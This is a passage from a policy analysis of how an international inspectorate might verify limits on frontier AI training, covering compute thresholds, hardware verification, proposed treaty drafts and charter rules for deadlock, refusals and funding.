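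In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule that began at 10^26 operations would have missed those models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for most plans that rely on monitoring compute, though a reply points out that Anthropic's most powerful models may have used more.

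A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Inspectors would spend more and more of their time on models that were no longer at the frontier, while efficient new models stayed below the threshold. UNDOF is in a similar position, since it still has to police lines drawn for two armies in 1974.

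Developers are looking for a better measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. This measure takes account of more efficient methods, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes that it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its answers and actions. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. For instance, a model that never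 learned to use the letter Z would predict text worse but could still be extremely capable.

### Why more assurance can expose more secrets

In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept and how much spying it would risk. Daley points out that neither came from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

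AI faces a version of this conflict between transparency and security. Daley draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the civilian economy. Missile silos are easy to recognise and have no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and may stand in a factory full of commercial secrets. A large AI data centre falls between the two, because it is easy to see from outside but its chips may serve customers, scientists, intelligence agencies and the army.

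To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Enforcing limits on research itself would require even more access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers methods that include reviewing all the code for training runs and scanning users' prompts and models' answers for signs of forbidden work.

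Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Even routine totals may reveal a laboratory's schedule when an analyst combines them with satellite images and hiring records, and future AI systems may extract more from the same data. An inspected state that fears this will share less. Its rival then has more doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more access. The argument draws on the history of arms control, since no AI agreement has yet gone through such a cycle. Inspections also give away little if they only repeat what the rival's spies already know.

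Even companies that disclose information voluntarily worry about helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing OpenAI's figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still say that material had been redacted and whether this affected its findings, which is more than readers of the Darfur mission's reports were ever told. But Anthropic had invited its evaluators, and a government would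 have more to hide from inspectors working partly for its rival.

### Proving a claim without revealing the model

Engineers are trying to ease this conflict with methods that confirm one fact and conceal everything else. A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could in theory show that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the weights or the data, but Ansari reports that such proofs take far too much computation for large training runs. The usual substitute is to repeat samples of the run on a neutral cluster, but both sides would have to trust whoever built and guarded that cluster.

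Another method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that even the chip's owner cannot look into. The developer loads the model, the inspectors load a test that both sides have approved, and only the result comes out. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature. Ansari thinks the method is better suited to small tests than to verifying a training run on thousands of chips. Similar features on ordinary processors have repeatedly had security flaws.

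A third design puts a separate guard processor next to each AI chip, in a case that erases its secrets if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. To avoid the need for such a processor, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The record would help inspectors check a declaration later, but not determine whether the declared work was allowed.

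Ansari argues that these devices should work like the IAEA's seals, which a state can break but not without leaving traces. Even a government with an excellent laboratory could not secretly alter thousands of chips one at a time, but it might hide a flaw in the design or at the factory, and every chip from that production run would then carry it. Inspectors would so need to examine the supply chain as well as the data centre, and chip makers also have secrets to protect.

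### Experts, pay and the pace of change

Most people who can judge whether a training log is genuine have skills that AI companies want. Leading companies pay many researchers several times what an experienced inspector would earn on the UN's salary scale. An inspectorate could borrow experts from governments or companies, but UNSCOM's experience in Iraq shows the danger of relying on staff who have another employer. Experts the inspectorate trained itself might soon leave for a company they had inspected.

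Because experts are scarce, technicians can count chips, check seals and install sensors, while a small team of specialists examines logs and test results. Missions can also use existing evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place people from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This could increase the supply of experienced evaluators, although the company can end the arrangement, as a host government can end a mission.

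Higher pay would not help inspection rules keep up with AI. Nuclear inspectors took about four years to get from the start of the 93+2 reforms to an approved Additional Protocol. If AI efficiency improved sixfold every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 1,300-fold in that time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Rules for AI inspectors would need technical annexes that a committee could revise within months, and governments would have to trust that committee not to change the agreement's basic terms.

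Testing could begin before governments agree on any rules. Daley cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods later used to verify the nuclear test ban. He argues that AI needs the same kind of joint testing in much shorter cycles. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls as a trial, for example by timing replies from chips sold abroad to check that they are still in the country that bought them. Smugglers have strong reasons to defeat such checks, so a trial would show how the methods perform against people trying to cheat.

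## Treaty texts: proposed AI oversight bodies measured against the record

Engineers can test these methods before governments agree on anything, but only a treaty can give inspectors the right to use them in another country. No such treaty existed at the start of December 2026, though several political calls had been made for one and researchers had worked out some of the rules in detail.

### Calls for an oversight body

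The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI has the most governments behind it. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access". They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

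By 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the absentees. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement when the UK chairs the G20.

Agreeing to explore an institution does not commit a state to joining it, and "enable verification" could mean anything from lending equipment to sending inspectors. The leaders also did not say who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, or what the states would then do.

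On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Verifying a risk means finding out what a model can do, whereas an arms inspector verifies compliance with a promise. Governments have not yet made such a promise about AI. The UN already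 has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI, but neither has inspectors.

France hosted a smaller group on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to follow safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, and to accept independent evaluation. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format. The standard format would make results easier to compare, but if each company decides what is sensitive, it can withhold the findings outsiders most need.

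In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company admit permanent outside evaluators (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards that limit how fast they advance, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei took the proposed ban to the UN Security Council on 23 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Anthropic had said earlier that a credible slowdown would require leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped too (Quartz, 2026). It has also proposed a global AI body, which the September call echoes (Hallas, 2026,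 *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*).

Anthropic would be one of the companies under inspection, so its support is useful but not impartial. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)). Critics also object to the order of Amodei's steps. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale he describes require a UN process from the start, and a body whose authority to certify and restrict dangerous systems does not come from one coalition. A UN process would give China less reason to dismiss the rules as a rival's, but a coalition could start sooner.

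### Who can inspect an AI company now

Outside evaluators mostly gain access to AI companies by invitation. Nolan reports that Amodei has promised Anthropic's permanent evaluators the right to publish without the company's editorial control. But the value of that right depends on what the company is still allowed to withhold as secret, as METR's redacted assessment showed.

Anthropic reportedly refused in September 2026 to submit a model to the British government's AI Security Institute. If the reports are correct, a company can welcome evaluators it has chosen while turning away a government's. The chosen evaluators may do excellent work, but the company is still picking its own inspectors, much as a government can invite several election monitors and quote the most favorable one.

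In the United States, President Trump brought AI executives together in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can fine its members, and most brokers must belong to it to deal with the public. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. An AI authority without compulsory membership or a regulator above it would have less power than FINRA over a company that disliked its findings.

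The European Union has oversight powers that do not depend on an invitation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, so no government has to accuse another.

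The EU can do this because companies want to sell to its 450 million people, but it has no such leverage over a foreign government's secret project. The law also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although some of the most serious risks may arise while a developer is using a new model only internally.

### Three designs for an inspectorate

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at MIRI, is the most complete treaty text. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much training would produce such an AI, the agreement would ban the training runs that might.

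No one could use more than 10^24 operations to train a model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need advance approval, as would their methods. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to find and register these chips, and would then update the register every 90 days. Inspectors from the United States and China would be on site wherever a monitored run was planned, and both would have to approve the run in writing before it started.

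An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would supervise a technical body that runs the system. The council would set the budget, which its members would fund. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a member of the UN, so the draft proposes an arrangement like the one that already allows the IAEA to inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States.

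*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national laws instead. Governments would first require companies to announce large training runs, then to submit risk assessments, and eventually to open their data centres to auditors. An International AI Agency would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes and check that each country's rules met a common standard. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips.

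This penalty is plausible because few companies make the chips. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A few governments could therefore enforce the rule. They could also exempt themselves, because a country that makes its own chips does not need permission to import them.

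Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new inspectorate with continuous remote monitoring as its first layer. It would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a government asked. An automatic alarm could also start a challenge inspection. The proposal responds to the record of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no government has ever requested a challenge inspection.

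| Question | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a violation? | Training above the limits or without approval, undeclared groups of chips, banned research | Training that breaks national rules, or a country without certified rules | Blank |
| Who can amend the definition? | The technical body's head for 30 days, then the US and China together | No draft article | Blank |
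| What access do inspectors get? | A continuing presence at declared sites, with access to code and data | Usage reports, then audits and inspections | Remote data, then site visits |
| Who starts an inspection? | Routine at declared sites; the council approves challenge inspections | No draft article | A schedule, a government's request or an automatic alarm |
| Who sees the findings? | The US and China see details of declared runs; the council may share sensitive information with others | No draft article | Members share information; details blank |
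| Who is responsible? | Each state, for everyone in its jurisdiction | The country that fails certification | Blank |
| What is the response? | Orders to pause training, sanctions, then stronger action to disrupt a project | Loss of chip imports | Blank |
| Who pays? | The members of the council | No draft article | Blank |
| When does it end? | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | No draft article | Blank |

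The September call leaves every row blank, which is normal for a political statement, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues were writing a short article, not a charter. But the blank rows include the questions that caused the most trouble in earlier missions, such as what counts as a violation and how to respond to one, which the Minsk agreements also left open.

The 2025 draft rightly makes each state responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction. A government that accepted this rule could not blame a secret training run on a private company, the way Russia blamed local rebels for the fighting in the Donbas.

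Belfield's agency would both spread the benefits of AI and police its risks, a double role similar to the IAEA's in nuclear energy. The benefits give poorer countries a reason to join, and participants in the Barbados summit proposed a similar benefit, regional pools of AI chips. But an agency that promotes a technology may be slow to publicise its dangers.

The policy researcher Akash Wasil has questioned whether an "IAEA for AI" is the right goal, and the IAEA's history gives several reasons for doubt. Its inspectors gained broad rights only after the failure in Iraq, they measure a substance rather than a capability, and a permanent member of the Security Council can protect a violator they report. These are stronger arguments against copying the IAEA as it is now than against creating a modest agency and strengthening it later, which is how the IAEA improved.

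### What happens when members disagree

A charter needs a rule for what happens when its members deadlock, as they often will. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the accused state's supporters can gather a very large majority to block it. On the Golan, the Security Council could respond to Israel's incursion only if it agreed to act, and it deadlocked and renewed the old mandate instead.

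In the 2025 draft, the effect of deadlock depends on what is being decided. If American and Chinese inspectors disagree about a training run, it cannot start. That favours caution, although either country could withhold approval just to slow the other down. But under Article III, challenge inspections need the council's approval, and the council's active decisions require consensus. Either country could therefore block a challenge inspection of its own sites. The other would still have its own intelligence and its inspectors at declared sites, but challenge inspections are meant for places where those are not enough.

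Deadlock in the council would also weaken the limits over time. The head of the technical body could tighten a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. At the computing rate used in the last section's examples, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. If better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, the rate given in the draft, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than seven months. Scher and colleagues would ban the research that produces such methods, but where the ban failed, the threshold would have to be lowered. It would be safer for an emergency change to stay in force unless the council voted to cancel it.

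The draft also gives the technical body's head a four-year term that the council can renew once. Because renewal takes consensus, either country could deny a second term to a head who had reported its violations. A longer, nonrenewable term would remove that threat.

Automatic alarms avoid the need for an accusation, but someone has to decide how sensitive to make them. Suppose the inspectorate watches 500 data centres, and each has a 2% chance of setting off a false alarm in any month. That makes 120 false alarms a year. If there is one real violation a year and the system has an 80% chance of detecting it, fewer than 1% of alarms will be real. The OPCW carries out 200 industry inspections a year, so 120 extra visits would be manageable. They might help, because a government could admit inspectors after an alarm without looking guilty. But if companies found the visits disruptive, governments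 would press the inspectorate to make its alarms less sensitive, and a state planning to cheat would have the most reason to support this.

### One refusal under two charters

An invented case illustrates the difference between these rules. A country has promised not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. It has a declared data centre with 50,000 chips, which could finish a banned run in about 58 days. Inspectors arrive for a scheduled visit on the day a secret run begins, but guards turn them away, saying the power system is unsafe.

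Under an accusation charter, nothing further happens until another member accuses the country of cheating. Other governments spend three weeks checking their satellite images and asking the country for an explanation. One of them then makes an accusation, but its evidence comes from an intercepted message that it does not want to reveal. An ally of the country asks for more time. The council votes on day 45, when the run is 78% complete. Even if the council approves the inspection, the country can spend several more days negotiating which rooms the team may enter.

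Under a clock charter, the refusal itself is a violation, whatever is happening inside. The country has three days to explain the problem and offer another way to check the site, such as reading sealed power meters outside the building. Inspectors try again on day 7. If they still cannot get in, the head of the inspectorate must publish a short finding on day 10 that gives the dates of the requests and refusals. On day 14, when the run is only 24% complete, the members that export chips suspend deliveries to the country, as they agreed to do when they joined. Deliveries resume once inspectors have checked the site.

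The deterrence condition shows how much the extra decisions matter. Suppose that under the accusation charter there is a 40% chance that a member accuses, a 50% chance that the council then agrees, and a 50% chance that governments then respond. The overall chance of a response is 10%. Suppose that under the clock charter there is a 95% chance that the inspectorate publishes its finding and a 40% chance that the exporters then keep their promise. The overall chance is 38%. If the country would lose four times as much from punishment as it gains by cheating, the chance of punishment must exceed 20% to deter it, so only the clock charter would do so.

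These numbers are invented, and a small change in the penalty reverses the result. If the country loses only as much from halted chip deliveries as it gains, the chance of punishment must exceed 50%, and the clock charter fails too. This is a realistic danger because the country already has the 50,000 chips it needs, so stopping new deliveries hurts its future projects without ending the current run.

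The clock charter could fail in other ways. Exporters might decide that a large customer is too valuable to punish. The country might also have hidden a second data centre, and no clock starts at a site that inspectors do not know about. Or it could let the inspectors in on day 9 and show them chips running permitted work. A developer can delete a training log in seconds, so the site would need sealed recorders that kept running during the refusal. If training efficiency rose sixfold a year, then after two years the country could train a model as capable as the banned one in less than two days, before the inspectors' second attempt.

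A state would sometimes refuse an inspection out of real fear for its security, not to hide a violation. Iran, for example, has had reason to fear that inspection results could help an attacker choose bombing targets. A charter that punished every refusal would treat such a state as if it were cheating. The alternative check within three days is meant for these cases, but it works only if the equipment is already in place and the state trusts whoever receives the data.

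The accusation charter has the advantage that a council can recognize when a refusal is a misunderstanding, or when punishing it would make matters worse. In the 1990 dispute over unscanned railcars at Votkinsk, an automatic penalty might have damaged a treaty that both governments wanted to keep. A clock charter could allow for such cases by letting a large majority of members stop the clock, so that the accused state and one ally could not stop it alone.

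### What to put in a charter

Routine access should not depend on suspicion. The United States and Russia used their New START inspection quota for years because requesting a visit did not imply an accusation. An AI charter could set a yearly quota and let inspectors choose the sites at short notice. The strongest objection is that a quota covers only declared sites, and cheating is more likely elsewhere. A charter would therefore also need alarms, tips and a right to visit undeclared places, but governments are more likely to use those rights if they also have routine inspections.

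The main text should define a violation broadly enough to include refusing access or tampering with equipment. Technical limits belong in an annex that experts can change within weeks. Otherwise they would go out of date as UNDOF's have, but much faster. Many governments will raise the serious objection that this lets unelected experts rewrite a treaty after it has been signed, so the experts' powers should be narrow. For example, they could lower a threshold by up to a fixed factor each year, but any new kind of restriction would need the members' consent.

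Reports should go automatically to every member by a set date, so that the head of an inspectorate cannot hold one back to please the host, as the mission in Darfur did with its findings on Tawilla. But AI inspectors would see commercial and military secrets, and some members would use them. Inspectors could send all members the conclusion, the reason for it and a list of what they were not allowed to see, and keep code and technical data at the site. Governments would then have to rely more on the inspectors' judgement because they could not see the evidence, so inspectors from rival countries should sign the same report or publish their disagreement.

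Governments should agree on the first response to a violation before anyone knows who will commit one. In Ukraine, nothing obliged the EU to tighten its sanctions when monitors reported a violation. The agreed response should be small enough for governments to carry out and should end when access returns. The counterargument is that governments may not keep a promise to punish. Iran's case also shows that penalties can return on schedule without bringing the inspectors back. Agreeing in advance is still worthwhile because it removes one excuse for delay, but it cannot make governments willing to act.

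Who funds and employs inspectors affects whom they fear to offend. Egypt and Israel help to pay for the Sinai observers and have defended them, which is a good argument for making the main parties pay, as the 2025 draft would. But if two countries provide the whole budget, either can cripple the inspectorate by withholding its share, so the charter should require a reserve that covers at least a year's work. UNSCOM's experience also suggests that inspectors should work for the organisation, not for a member state. Such inspectors would be expensive, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior frontier AI engineers at $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW loses expertise because it limits most staff to seven years. An AI inspectorate should not copy that limit, although people who stay longer may care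 more about the institution's survival.

A charter also needs a rule for when inspectors can no longer do their job. UNMOGIP has continued for more than fifty years since India stopped cooperating, partly because nobody has to vote on its future. But an expiry date alone is not enough, as UNDOF's routine renewals show. A better rule would link review of the mission to its performance. If inspectors could not enter a required site for six months, the inspectorate would have to state publicly that it could no longer verify the agreement there, and the members would have to restore access, change the mandate or close that part of the mission.

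This rule could reward the violator. A government that disliked inspections could keep inspectors out for six months and wait for the others to close the mission, so closing the mission should not cancel the country's obligations or restore its chip deliveries. Some governments will prefer to keep a dormant mission because they may need it later, as the members of the old Marshall Plan organisation did. The rule would still allow this, but they would have to admit that the mission was dormant.

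### Whether the great powers would sign

The hardest objection to a strong charter is that the countries whose participation matters most would reject it. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown. Neither the United States nor China signed the September call or the Paris declaration. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They also admit that the agreement would mean giving up America's technological lead and risking the exposure of sensitive information. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks AI arms control may be imperative but will be difficult to achieve.

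Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, better drafting may not help, because the least inspection that would reassure Washington may reveal more than Beijing can safely show, or the reverse. Supporters of a strong charter reply that governments' views can change quickly after an accident, as they did about nuclear safeguards after the discovery of Iraq's programme. Scher and colleagues want a treaty text ready for such a moment. Preparing one takes little effort, but a government frightened by an accident may also decide to develop AI faster in secret.

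The other countries could start without the two great powers, but they would have limited leverage. The Netherlands, which signed both declarations, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. But most of the chip designers are American, and most of the manufacturing is in Taiwan. A coalition without the United States could inspect its own members and control what companies sold in its markets, but it could not inspect the data centres where most frontier models are trained. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a pause by countries further behind would achieve even less.

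The great powers might more easily accept a narrower promise, such as Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, because a government has much less to gain from breaking that ban than from secretly training the world's best model. If cheating is worth a quarter as much as in the invented case and the loss from punishment stays the same, the chance of punishment needs to exceed about 6% to deter it, instead of 20%. But the ban would be harder to verify, since a small team could break it with a model that already exists. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has never had inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in violation of it.

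The great powers might also accept a broad charter if it were weak, with voluntary access and no agreed response. The new body could then become an example of what Lipson calls organised hypocrisy. But the IAEA also began with narrow powers, and a weak inspectorate could train staff, test equipment and build a record that a stronger one would need.

Much depends on whether members can strengthen the body later over the objections of a few. The OPCW's members could act by a two-thirds vote, which let them override Russia and start naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, while the OSCE needed unanimity, so its mandate in Ukraine stayed the same. Given this history, the United States and China each have good reason to demand a veto over amendments before signing.
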